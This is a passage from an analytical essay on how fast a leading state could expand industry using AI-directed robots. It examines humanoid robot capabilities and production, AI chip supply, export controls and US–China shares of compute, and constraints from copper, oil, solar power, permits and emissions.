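All three factors are speculative, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, and multiplying them probably counts some gains twice. Top firms are more productive partly because they hire better workers and own better equipment, and advice cannot give every firm better equipment. Wages vary with region and seniority as well as skill. Doubling the number of workers won't double output if they have to share the same machines. More cautious inputs, which are also guesses, give a total far below tenfold. If workers improve by a factor of 1.5, organisations improve by 1.17 (based on Binder's assumption that good management closes a third of the gap between plants), and the extra workers add another factor of 1.5, output rises about 2.6 times.

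In the free-labour case of Binder's model, industry has unlimited workers at no cost, yet electricity output still takes 7.2 years to reach eight times today's level. Running around the clock shortens this only to about five years. A tenfold rise in physical output within a few years would therefore require much more output from each power station and furnace, or new technology. In a race, AI direction may help the leader mainly by letting it start building robot factories before capable robots exist.

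### Robots in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. At 9% a year, the stock doubles every eight years. A traditional industrial robot is an arm that repeats one programmed motion and works best when engineers design the production line around it.

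An industrial explosion would need machines that can switch between tasks. The best-known attempts to build them are humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape that lets them work in places designed for people. Counts vary widely. The federation found that about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated in Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers produced about 16,000.

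Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). A Chinese industry committee put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Counterpoint's worldwide total for the first nine months was lower, at just over 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, since the federation excludes consumer and military machines. Shipments are growing very fast by any of these counts, but from a tiny base.

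Many humanoid robots do little productive work. According to The Straits Times, research institutions bought many of those sold in 2025, and companies bought others to generate training data. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant. ITHome reported that growth in late 2026 came mostly from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

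The average price of a humanoid robot from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, from about $82,600 to about $23,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Fortune (2026) reported that Bank of America estimates the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, while a Western pilot machine costs $90,000 to $100,000 to produce. A complete system ready for factory work costs 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns (roughly $100,000 to $230,000), according to a study cited in Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*.

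A robot's purchase price matters less than its price per employee replaced. Binder's central figures come to $7,500 per employee, for a robot working round the clock at human speed. The Chinese company UBTech admits that its Walker S2 achieves only 30 to 50% of a human worker's productivity, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. A $100,000 system working round the clock at half human speed would replace about two employees, at $50,000 each. That is almost seven times Binder's central figure and not far from the tenfold increase he tests. Growth falls by about two-fifths in that test, though it also raises the cost of computing. UBTech hopes to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027.

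In factories, humanoids can reliably do one simple handling task in surroundings that people have prepared for them. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reported that humanoids at a Chinese bearing maker load and move parts with a success rate above 98%. Each loading cycle takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn to hold the parts steadily. The report forecasts that wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car plants will remain beyond humanoids for at least eight years. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure 02 humanoid loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in eleven months, about one every 50 seconds, and did nothing else. According to Centrum.cz, humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes, or when something unplanned happens.

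Humanoid robots have similar trouble outside factories. The Chinese manufacturer Agibot had six of them run a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store*. They completed 1,730 tasks, and the four that served customers coped. The cleaning robot came upon a full rubbish bin, left its route, wandered out of the shop and did not find its way back. The restocking robot could not keep up. Such machines would face far more interruptions on a building site, where the surroundings change every day.

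### How many humanoids factories could make

Even if humanoid robots became able to do most manual work, factories would still have to build them. Denain and Rivière ask how many humanoids per year the world could be producing by the end of 2030, assuming that the robots reach this level, that demand surges as a result at the end of 2027, and that money doesn't limit production.

The first delay is building the factories. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China if builders hurry, and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American car plant can convert to a new product in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. People could build and run these plants before any robot was able to.

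The scarcest components are reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year, and the typical design needs six of those, so current output would support only 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any. Cameras, bearings and batteries are far more plentiful. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, suppliers have not expanded because demand is too low to justify dedicated production lines, and without those lines the parts stay too expensive for demand to grow.

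Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand would break this deadlock, because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the precision of chipmaking. Output could plausibly rise 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. They checked this estimate against how production responded to wartime demand. American output of fighter planes, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and then 2.8-fold a year. Cases like this suggested 10 to 30 million humanoids a year, but they settled on a lower estimate because of the limits on factories and parts. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would lower the estimate further.

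The estimate is roughly consistent with Binder's model, in which the number of robots passes 20 million about four years into the changeover. If production grew at a steady rate from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 15 million over three years and then held level for a fourth, manufacturers would have built roughly 10 to 25 million robots over the four years. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build other robots, which would speed up production in later years. They also assume the leap in ability instead of predicting it. Smart Analytics Global and Bank of America, which expect no such leap, give much lower figures for 2030 of half a million and 1.2 million respectively.

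Supply is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle once robots are good enough, and electricity would probably hold back growth more. The larger uncertainty is when robots will be good enough.

### Whether human-level AI brings capable robots with it

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and he sees early signs of this in current systems. Language models can direct robot arms and fly drones, and models trained on recordings of people operating robots can fold laundry and assemble boxes. He also doubts that robots need excellent hands. Amputees have farmed and welded with a hook made of two rigid fingers, and tools can be mounted directly on a robot arm.

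Recent evidence gives his view some support. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model that nobody designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and a camera. The head of one robotics laboratory quoted in the article expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

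Many roboticists reject the idea that the advances behind chatbots will carry over to movement, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The most advanced robots run on vision-language-action models, which are trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images and instructions into movements. These robots can do complex tasks they were trained on but usually fail at others. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, said the idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed. However, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task.

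Demonstration videos do not settle the dispute. Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties. The public cannot test robots the way it can test chatbots.

Binder and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to, because Binder argues about what follows if AI can do everything a remote worker can, while LeCun and Hurst doubt that present methods will produce a machine that can handle unfamiliar physical situations. If the sceptics are right, AI that meets Binder's definition may be a long way off. In the meantime, AI could match people at writing, programming and planning but not at controlling a machine in real time. If AI levelled off there, the leader would have an almost unlimited supply of AI managers and engineers, but people would still do much of the physical work. AI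 would then direct human workers for a long time, not just in a short first stage, and growth would still depend on the size of the workforce.

Better control would not fix every hardware problem either. Binder is right that industrial arms are good enough, but mobile humanoids are much less proven. The robot at BMW worked about 1,250 hours in eleven months, equivalent to less than eight weeks of continuous running. A $100,000 system that works at half human speed and replaces labour at $30 an hour needs about 6,700 hours, or nine months of continuous running, to cover its price. Cheaper robots would not have to last as long. But if technology is frozen, the leader must expand with the robots that exist when progress stops, and the humanoids of late 2026 would not be good enough.

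## Chips and the size of the AI workforce

In Binder's model, the AI that controls robots runs in data centres, alongside the AI that replaces office workers, so the size of a state's AI workforce depends on how many chips it has. While AI keeps improving, a developer can use extra chips to train a better model or to run more copies of the current one. Once AI plateaus, extra chips can only run more copies, which adds workers or working hours but doesn't make the workers more capable.

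### Counting the workers

If C is the computation a state's chips can usefully perform each second, and c is what one AI worker needs, the number of workers is

N = C / c.

Binder's $425,000 server has eight Nvidia chips, which he rates at 30 PFLOP/s in total. (One PFLOP/s is a million billion arithmetic operations a second.) The hardware accounts for about $275,000 of the cost, and the building, cooling, power supply and networking for the rest. Carlsmith's central estimate is that 1 PFLOP/s matches a human brain, so by that estimate one server runs 30 workers at once. They work all 8,760 hours of the year, and a human employee works about 2,000, so the server replaces 30 × 8,760/2,000, or about 130 full-time employees. That is roughly $3,300 of computing per employee, less than half the cost of the robot body. If those employees earned $70,000 a year each, the server would save enough in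 wages to cover its price in 17 days.

The figure of 30 PFLOP/s is probably about double the correct one. Binder's server contains eight Nvidia H100 chips. A September 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei puts the H100 at about 2 PFLOP/s for the same kind of arithmetic, so the server would provide about 16 PFLOP/s and replace about 70 employees. Binder may have used Nvidia's advertised figure for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero.

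A factor of two hardly matters next to the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range. The table assumes that the range extends equally far on both sides of his central estimate. The middle columns use Binder's server, and the last column uses the world's stock of AI chips, at 2 PFLOP/s per H100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts that stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

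| Computation per AI worker | Employees one server replaces | Computing cost per employee | Employees the world's AI chips could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 13,000 | $33 | 15 billion |
| 0.1 PFLOP/s | 1,300 | $330 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 130 | $3,300 | 150 million |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 13 | $33,000 | 15 million |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 1.3 | $330,000 | 1.5 million |

In the first row, chips hardly matter to the race, because even a minor power would have more AI workers than it could use. In the last row, the computing needed to replace one employee costs almost five years' wages. AI that expensive would barely count as AGI under Binder's definition, which requires a competitive cost. The fourth row is more troublesome, because AI labour would still be cheap at $33,000 per employee, but all the AI chips in the world would replace only 15 million people, and the side with more chips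 would have a large advantage in labour.

Binder regards the brain estimate as generous, since specialised AI already does many tasks with less computation. But the size of the workforce depends on how much computation AI needs when progress stops, and the first system to match people may be much less efficient than a brain. It stays that inefficient if technology is frozen, but if research continues, c can fall even though the AI gets no smarter, and the same chips then run more workers.

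C is also uncertain, because chips often sit idle waiting for data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also includes memory and communication between chips, so counting only arithmetic operations can misjudge how fast a workforce is growing. Many chips are also used for other things. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, a large part of the world's AI computing is not used by the leading AI companies. A government that wanted the whole workforce in the table would therefore have to take chips from their current users.

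### Training once and running many copies

A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the chips more than doubles the output. Let T be the computation spent on training a model and I the computation spent on running it. The argument depends on two assumptions.

- With the same model, twice as much running computation gives twice the output, because twice as many copies are at work.
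- Developers can trade one kind of computation for the other. If they cut training by a factor of x, they can keep output the same by multiplying running computation by x^b.

Reducing T all the way to 1 under the second assumption means multiplying I by T^b. Output is therefore proportional to

I × T^b.

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that b is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. A country that doubles its chips can double both T and I, so at b = 1 its output quadruples. A leader with seven times as many chips as the follower would produce 49 times the output. If AI workers also make the chips, growth speeds up over time, because every doubling of training computation also doubles the growth rate.

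Epoch AI expects the trade to work only over a few orders of magnitude, and only until more training stops meaningfully improving performance on the task. If larger training runs no longer help, T^b becomes a constant and output is proportional to I. Seven times the chips then give seven times the output, and an economy of AI workers building chips grows exponentially at a constant rate.

A country can still expand its AI workforce by running more copies of its models. Doubling its chips doubles its skilled workforce as soon as the new chips are switched on, while human engineers take two decades to raise and educate. The country can also make a one-off gain by using the chips that were training new models to run workers instead. In Epoch AI's worked example, half of the chips do training, so this switch would double the workforce. Followers can benefit in both ways too, and one that obtained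 the leader's model could copy it just as freely and would save the cost of training.

Some increasing returns might continue after AI intelligence plateaus. Developers can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on a larger model's answers, so that it matches the larger model's ability but needs less computing power to run. After the plateau, more training would reduce the computing power each AI worker needs without making it more intelligent. This would favour the side with more chips, but only until further training stopped producing these savings.

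### How the industry makes an AI chip

Making an AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. Japan produces roughly 90% of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the process. Fabrication plants turn the wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the dies in leading AI chips.

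Other plants make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built from stacked memory dies. In the packaging stage, manufacturers mount the logic dies and the memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. A fault at this stage can ruin everything in the package, and the loss grows as packages get larger. The finished chips go into servers, which go into data centres.

In Epoch AI's model of Huawei's production, turning a blank memory wafer into a finished AI chip takes about five months. Adding factories takes years. In 2020, the United States began offering TSMC incentives to build in Arizona, and TSMC's investment there has reached $165 billion for up to six plants. But the Council on Foreign Relations expects the American share of leading-edge manufacturing to reach only about 28% by 2032. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth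 memory (HBM) at the end of 2025. The consultancy SemiAnalysis expects that rate to reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

Memory was the bottleneck in 2026. TSMC had $1 billion worth of finished iPhone processors that Apple's assemblers could not use because they lacked ordinary memory chips, according to TechSpot's *Tsmc articles*. Epoch AI reports that even Nvidia, the largest buyer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is reducing the memory of its next flagship chip because HBM is scarce and expensive. In China, HBM supply limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. The country's lack of advanced lithography, which limits the quality of each chip, will take longer to solve.

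### Whether chips would hold back an industrial explosion

After Binder published the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a commenter objected that chips might be the main bottleneck, because the industry's extreme complexity and long lead times could make it very difficult to double the output of cutting-edge chips every year with existing technology. He doubted this would prevent a fairly fast explosion but thought chips might become the constraint later, perhaps after the economy's fourth doubling. Another commenter suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that older kinds of chip production were not.

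Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that a growing economy can make up for long lead times by building more chip plants in advance. By his method, if chip plants take three years to start production and the economy grows at 0.6 a year, the capital committed to them has to be e^(0.6 × 3), or about six, times what it would be with no delay. Data centres make up 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing mix of industries, so even a sixfold rise in their whole share would bring it to only 3%. Chips are also cheap to make today. Epoch AI estimates that four leading designers spent about $53 billion on components in 2025.

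That answer works for an economy that has been growing fast for years, with new chip plants always on the way. But in the first years of a race, more spending can't produce new chip plants right away. Binder accepts this distinction. He doubts that chips would delay the transition either, but says he has not studied it in detail and that his model could miss a bottleneck within a larger industry.

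Binder's model reaches 20 million robots about four years into the changeover, which allows a rough test of whether chips would limit the workforce. At 1 PFLOP/s each, the robots would need the equivalent of 10 million H100s, less than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. At 10 PFLOP/s each, they would need 100 million, about as many as Nvidia could make in 2028. At 100 PFLOP/s each, they would need a billion, and a chip shortage would delay the changeover. AI office workers would need chips too. The dispute therefore depends more on how much computing an AI worker uses than on how fast anyone can build chip plants.

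Much of the recent growth in AI computing power comes from better chips, and chips would stop improving if technology were frozen. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, which is fast enough for an industry that doubles every year. Epoch AI adds that the rate was roughly sixfold in 2023 and may still be slowing. Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to ship 5.9 million in 2026, an increase of 31%. If chips stopped improving and their number grew at that rate, yearly output would take more than two and a half years to double.

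Unit numbers understate the growth in manufacturing, because newer chips contain more silicon. Unit shipments can also grow much faster than Nvidia's, as shipments of Google's TPU chips did when they rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026. Still, Epoch AI says that a faster build-up of computing would require "dramatic economic changes", since companies already spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. An automated industry would be such a change, so chips are more likely to slow the first doublings than the later ones, unless AI workers turn out to need far more than 1 PFLOP/s.

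### American and Chinese shares

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the world stock in the table is divided in these proportions, and each worker takes 1 PFLOP/s to replace, AI would replace about 108 million employees in the United States and 15 million in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and other sources to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The data centre could replace about 700,000 employees, but it has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

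The Chinese share is hard to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for China's large clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing in China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. In a confrontation, the United States could try to have the rented chips cut off, but it could not do the same with smuggled chips.

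The gap between American and Chinese companies is even wider in production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power. Most of Huawei's 2026 chips use smuggled memory, a slower substitute for HBM, or foreign memory from a stockpile that is running out. If Huawei used only HBM from Chinese suppliers, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

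Epoch AI's comparison looks somewhat less lopsided when the chips run AI workers that have stopped improving. The speed of a trained model often depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. By that measure, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, so the gap in useful workers remains enormous.

But the American lead is in designing and owning chips, and most of the manufacturing is in Taiwan. If a war or blockade stopped production there, Nvidia would have little to sell. China would suffer too, and Epoch AI estimates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the American economy. A leading country that depends on Taiwan cannot count on buying chips at its present rate in such a crisis, when it would want more AI workers.

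### Export controls and China's own chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also restricts sales of advanced lithography machines and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2025 it reopened sales of one older chip, Nvidia's H200. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that only approved customers can buy the H200, that the chips must be inspected on American soil and are subject to a 25% duty, and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still barred.

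By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed 879,868 of the 3,444,160 older Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had applied to send to China, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*. The licensed chips provide about as much computing as Huawei will produce in the whole year. It is unclear how many arrived. China at first blocked the imports, and the US official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that there had been very few deliveries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A change in export policy could therefore add more to a follower's computing than several years of its own investment.

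A US rule issued on 16 November 2026 restricts the rental of American AI chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to use controlled American chips if they rent out more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing to companies headquartered in China or some 20 other countries and territories. That much computing could replace some 6,600 employees at 1 PFLOP/s per worker. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

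Enforcement has been patchy. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says four Chinese AI companies built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China.

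China's own chips are improving but remain well behind Nvidia's. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print each layer in several passes, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI thinks Chinese machines that could replace ASML's are unlikely before 2030, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then. To compensate, Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically, starting with an AI chip due in 2030.

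Forecasts for China diverge after 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that China's share of AI computing, measured by power consumption, will rise only from about 11% to 15% by 2031. A contributor to the discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because it may have mastered EUV lithography by then and will have fewer problems with electricity. Both could be right if China masters EUV late, since the new machines would take several more years to make much difference to its stock of chips.

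### How long a lead lasts if buying stops

If the leader stopped buying chips at the end of 2026, for example after production in Taiwan ceased, its AI workforce would not shrink immediately because most of its chips would be new. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI computing. Chips last several years, although experts dispute how many. If they lasted five years and the stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year, as Stanford's figures indicate, about 90% of the computing would still work three years after the last purchase and 70% after four. Nearly all the remaining chips would fail in the fifth year.

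The follower would meanwhile keep adding chips. If the world stock plus Nvidia's 2026 output is split according to current national shares, the United States would have the equivalent of about 29 million H100s at the end of 2026 and China about 4 million. Huawei could make around 1 million a year by 2028 with Chinese memory and, in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, 12 to 18 million in 2030. If output rose steadily in between, China would catch up with the United States early in 2031, a little over four years after the American purchases ended. The leader's chips would begin to wear out in large numbers at about the same time.

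If technology stopped improving, the follower would need longer to catch up. In Epoch AI's scenario for 2030, China processes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, but the extra wafers alone would raise Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to only about 2 million H100-equivalents a year. The rest of the increase depends on better chips and fewer defects. Unless China acquired the better methods that others already use, the American lead would last until the chips wore out.

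Efficiency gains could end the lead much sooner. The cost of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, according to Epoch AI. At the slowest of those rates, a follower with a seventh of the leader's chips could run as many workers as the leader within eleven months if the leader made no gains. The leader would normally make the same gains, since much of the improvement is in software that also runs on old chips. An efficiency gain threatens the lead only if the follower keeps it secret or if it requires new chips that the leader can no longer buy.

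## Energy, raw materials and the industrial base each side starts with

A state with enough chips and robots still needs metal and energy. Mining companies dig the easiest deposits first, so an economy that keeps doubling has to move to poorer ore and deeper wells, where each tonne takes more machinery. Machinery used in mines isn't available for making more machinery, so the self-reproduction rate falls.

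### Metals

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that the capital needed per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to ore grade, the share of metal in the rock. His reason is that when the grade halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for the same metal.

Copper is the most restrictive of the bulk metals. The average ore grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and nearly all of the 800 million tonnes ever mined is still in use. To double the world's buildings and equipment, miners would have to extract about as much copper as has ever been mined. Binder calculates that the last ore they dug would have a grade of 0.37%, which raises the capital needed per tonne by a factor of 1.4. The factor is 2 for an economy five times today's size and 3.3 for one ten times today's size.

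He then raises the capital that each kind of mining needs and recalculates the growth rate of an economy running round the clock, which starts at 0.79 a year.

| Capital needed per tonne or barrel | 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
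| All mining and drilling | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Over the first several doublings, he expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times today's capital, and iron and other ores about one and a half times. All the metals together then lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. The effect is small because mining makes up roughly 4% of the supply chain for investment goods, and a fast-growing economy consists largely of steel, whose ore is abundant.

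The estimate becomes unreliable at around ten times today's economy. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Ten times the present stock would also require about 7 billion more tonnes of copper, while estimates of all copper resources, including undiscovered ones, are 5 or 6 billion. Builders would have to switch to aluminium well before the economy reached that size. The switch needs no new technology, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

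Arndt and Philibert (2025) agree that there is enough copper and expect only a small fall in ore grade, but they assume demand grows about as fast as in recent decades. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the resources now in use could not support thirty times today's GDP. Binder's copper and oil figures support this objection for growth on that scale if production methods stay the same. But thirtyfold growth is about five doublings, and a race might be over after two or three.

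In a race, the speed of extraction is a bigger problem than the amount in the ground. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and recycling meets part of demand. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* projects that demand will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, and that supply could fall 10 million short. In Binder's model, a country that saves half its output and builds with a half-year lag quadruples its electricity output in 6.6 years. If a country with a quarter of the world's copper quadrupled its stock in the same time, it would need 600 million tonnes, or about 90 million a year, four times what all the world's mines produce. This overstates the need, since an economy of machine shops would not copy its houses and their wiring. But even a third of that amount would exceed present world production, and new mines often take more than a decade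 to open.

Robots also need dysprosium, a rare earth metal that keeps the strongest permanent magnets working at high temperatures. Producing one tonne means mining and processing 50 to 100 tonnes of other material, because the ore contains so little of it. Binder expects the capital needed per tonne to rise fourfold in an economy five times today's size. The extra cost barely affects the growth rate, but most of the ore comes from southern China and Myanmar. *The Future Demand and Supply of Critical Minerals* reports that China does almost all of the world's rare-earth processing, more than half of its lithium processing and about half of its copper smelting and refining. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths, including dysprosium. Motors without rare earths perform worse, so an American leader would have to build its own processing plants or accept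 heavier robots.

### Oil, gas and the cost of going electric

Fuel restricts growth more than metal does because people burn it. About half of the world's recoverable oil remains, some 1,500 billion barrels. Binder attributes about 500 billion of the barrels burned so far to building today's capital stock. Building a second stock that size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including what vehicles and furnaces would burn in the meantime. At that rate, the oil would run out when the world's capital was about two and a half to three times its present size. Binder writes in his main text that quadrupling the economy would largely exhaust reserves, which fits a count of construction oil alone. In his appendix, he puts the limit at about double.

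These are limits for the whole world. A country with a quarter of the world's capital could quadruple its economy without exhausting the world's oil, but to do so in 6.6 years it would have to buy or pump two to three times as much oil each year as the whole world produces now. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and there is enough coal for any plausible growth.

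The alternative is to run everything on electricity from other sources. Binder considers replacing the whole American energy supply with one technology at a time and recalculates the growth rate for each, assuming round-the-clock operation and before accounting for construction delays.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as now | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
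| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

Solar panels and batteries need more capital than gas turbines to supply the same power, so more of each year's output has to go into power before anything else can grow. If technology is frozen, the savings projected for 2030 may never happen, and the last row is the safest guide. Adding construction lags as long as Binder assumes lowers that row's growth rate to about 0.34, a doubling time of just over two years. The true cost is higher, because four hours of batteries would not power a country through the night, let alone a cloudy week.

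Binder's combined growth-rate estimate of 0.59 a year, which accounts for lags and more capital-intensive extraction, is too high for a country that gives up fossil fuels. To represent both poorer ore and the replacement of fossil fuels, he doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling. That lowers the growth rate by only 0.09, while his explicit calculation for solar power lowers it by 0.34 to 0.42. A leading country in a hurry would probably burn gas and coal through its first doublings and build the cleaner system later.

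### Permits, land, heat and emissions

American factories of 2017 had already paid for filters, safety equipment and environmental studies, so Binder's data include much of the cost of complying with regulation. This is one reason to take seriously the claim, in Moorhouse's summary of his interview with Binder, that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. The data leave out the time spent waiting for permits. A permit ties up little capital, so an economy already growing fast could apply years ahead and lose almost nothing. But at the start of a race nobody has applied ahead, so a two-year wait for power station permits would delay the whole changeover by about two years.

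The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* attributes most of the difficulty in supplying AI with power to institutions and regulation. It says the United States is technically capable of expanding gas production, pipelines and power plants fast enough, but that nuclear and solar power need further infrastructure that takes far longer to build than data centres. In an emergency, a government can remove legal obstacles by decree, though it would lose some political support, but it can't end a turbine shortage that way.

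There is enough land for the first few doublings. Solar farms produce a yearly average of about 10 watts per square metre, so matching all present American electricity would take about 49,000 square kilometres, roughly twice the area of Vermont. However, people live near much of that land and can object to the solar farms.

Waste heat puts a physical limit on energy use, but that limit is distant. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Six doublings would raise this to about 2.5 watts per square metre, not far below the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. One country would need far less additional energy than that to overtake another.

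Carbon dioxide would become a problem much sooner. China emits about 12 billion tonnes a year, and if it quadrupled its economy on the same fuels, the extra 36 billion tonnes would nearly match what the whole world emits now. But the damage would build up over decades, and a government that expects to win or lose within ten years may go ahead anyway. Other countries would have one more reason to try to stop the expansion.

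### What the United States and China start with

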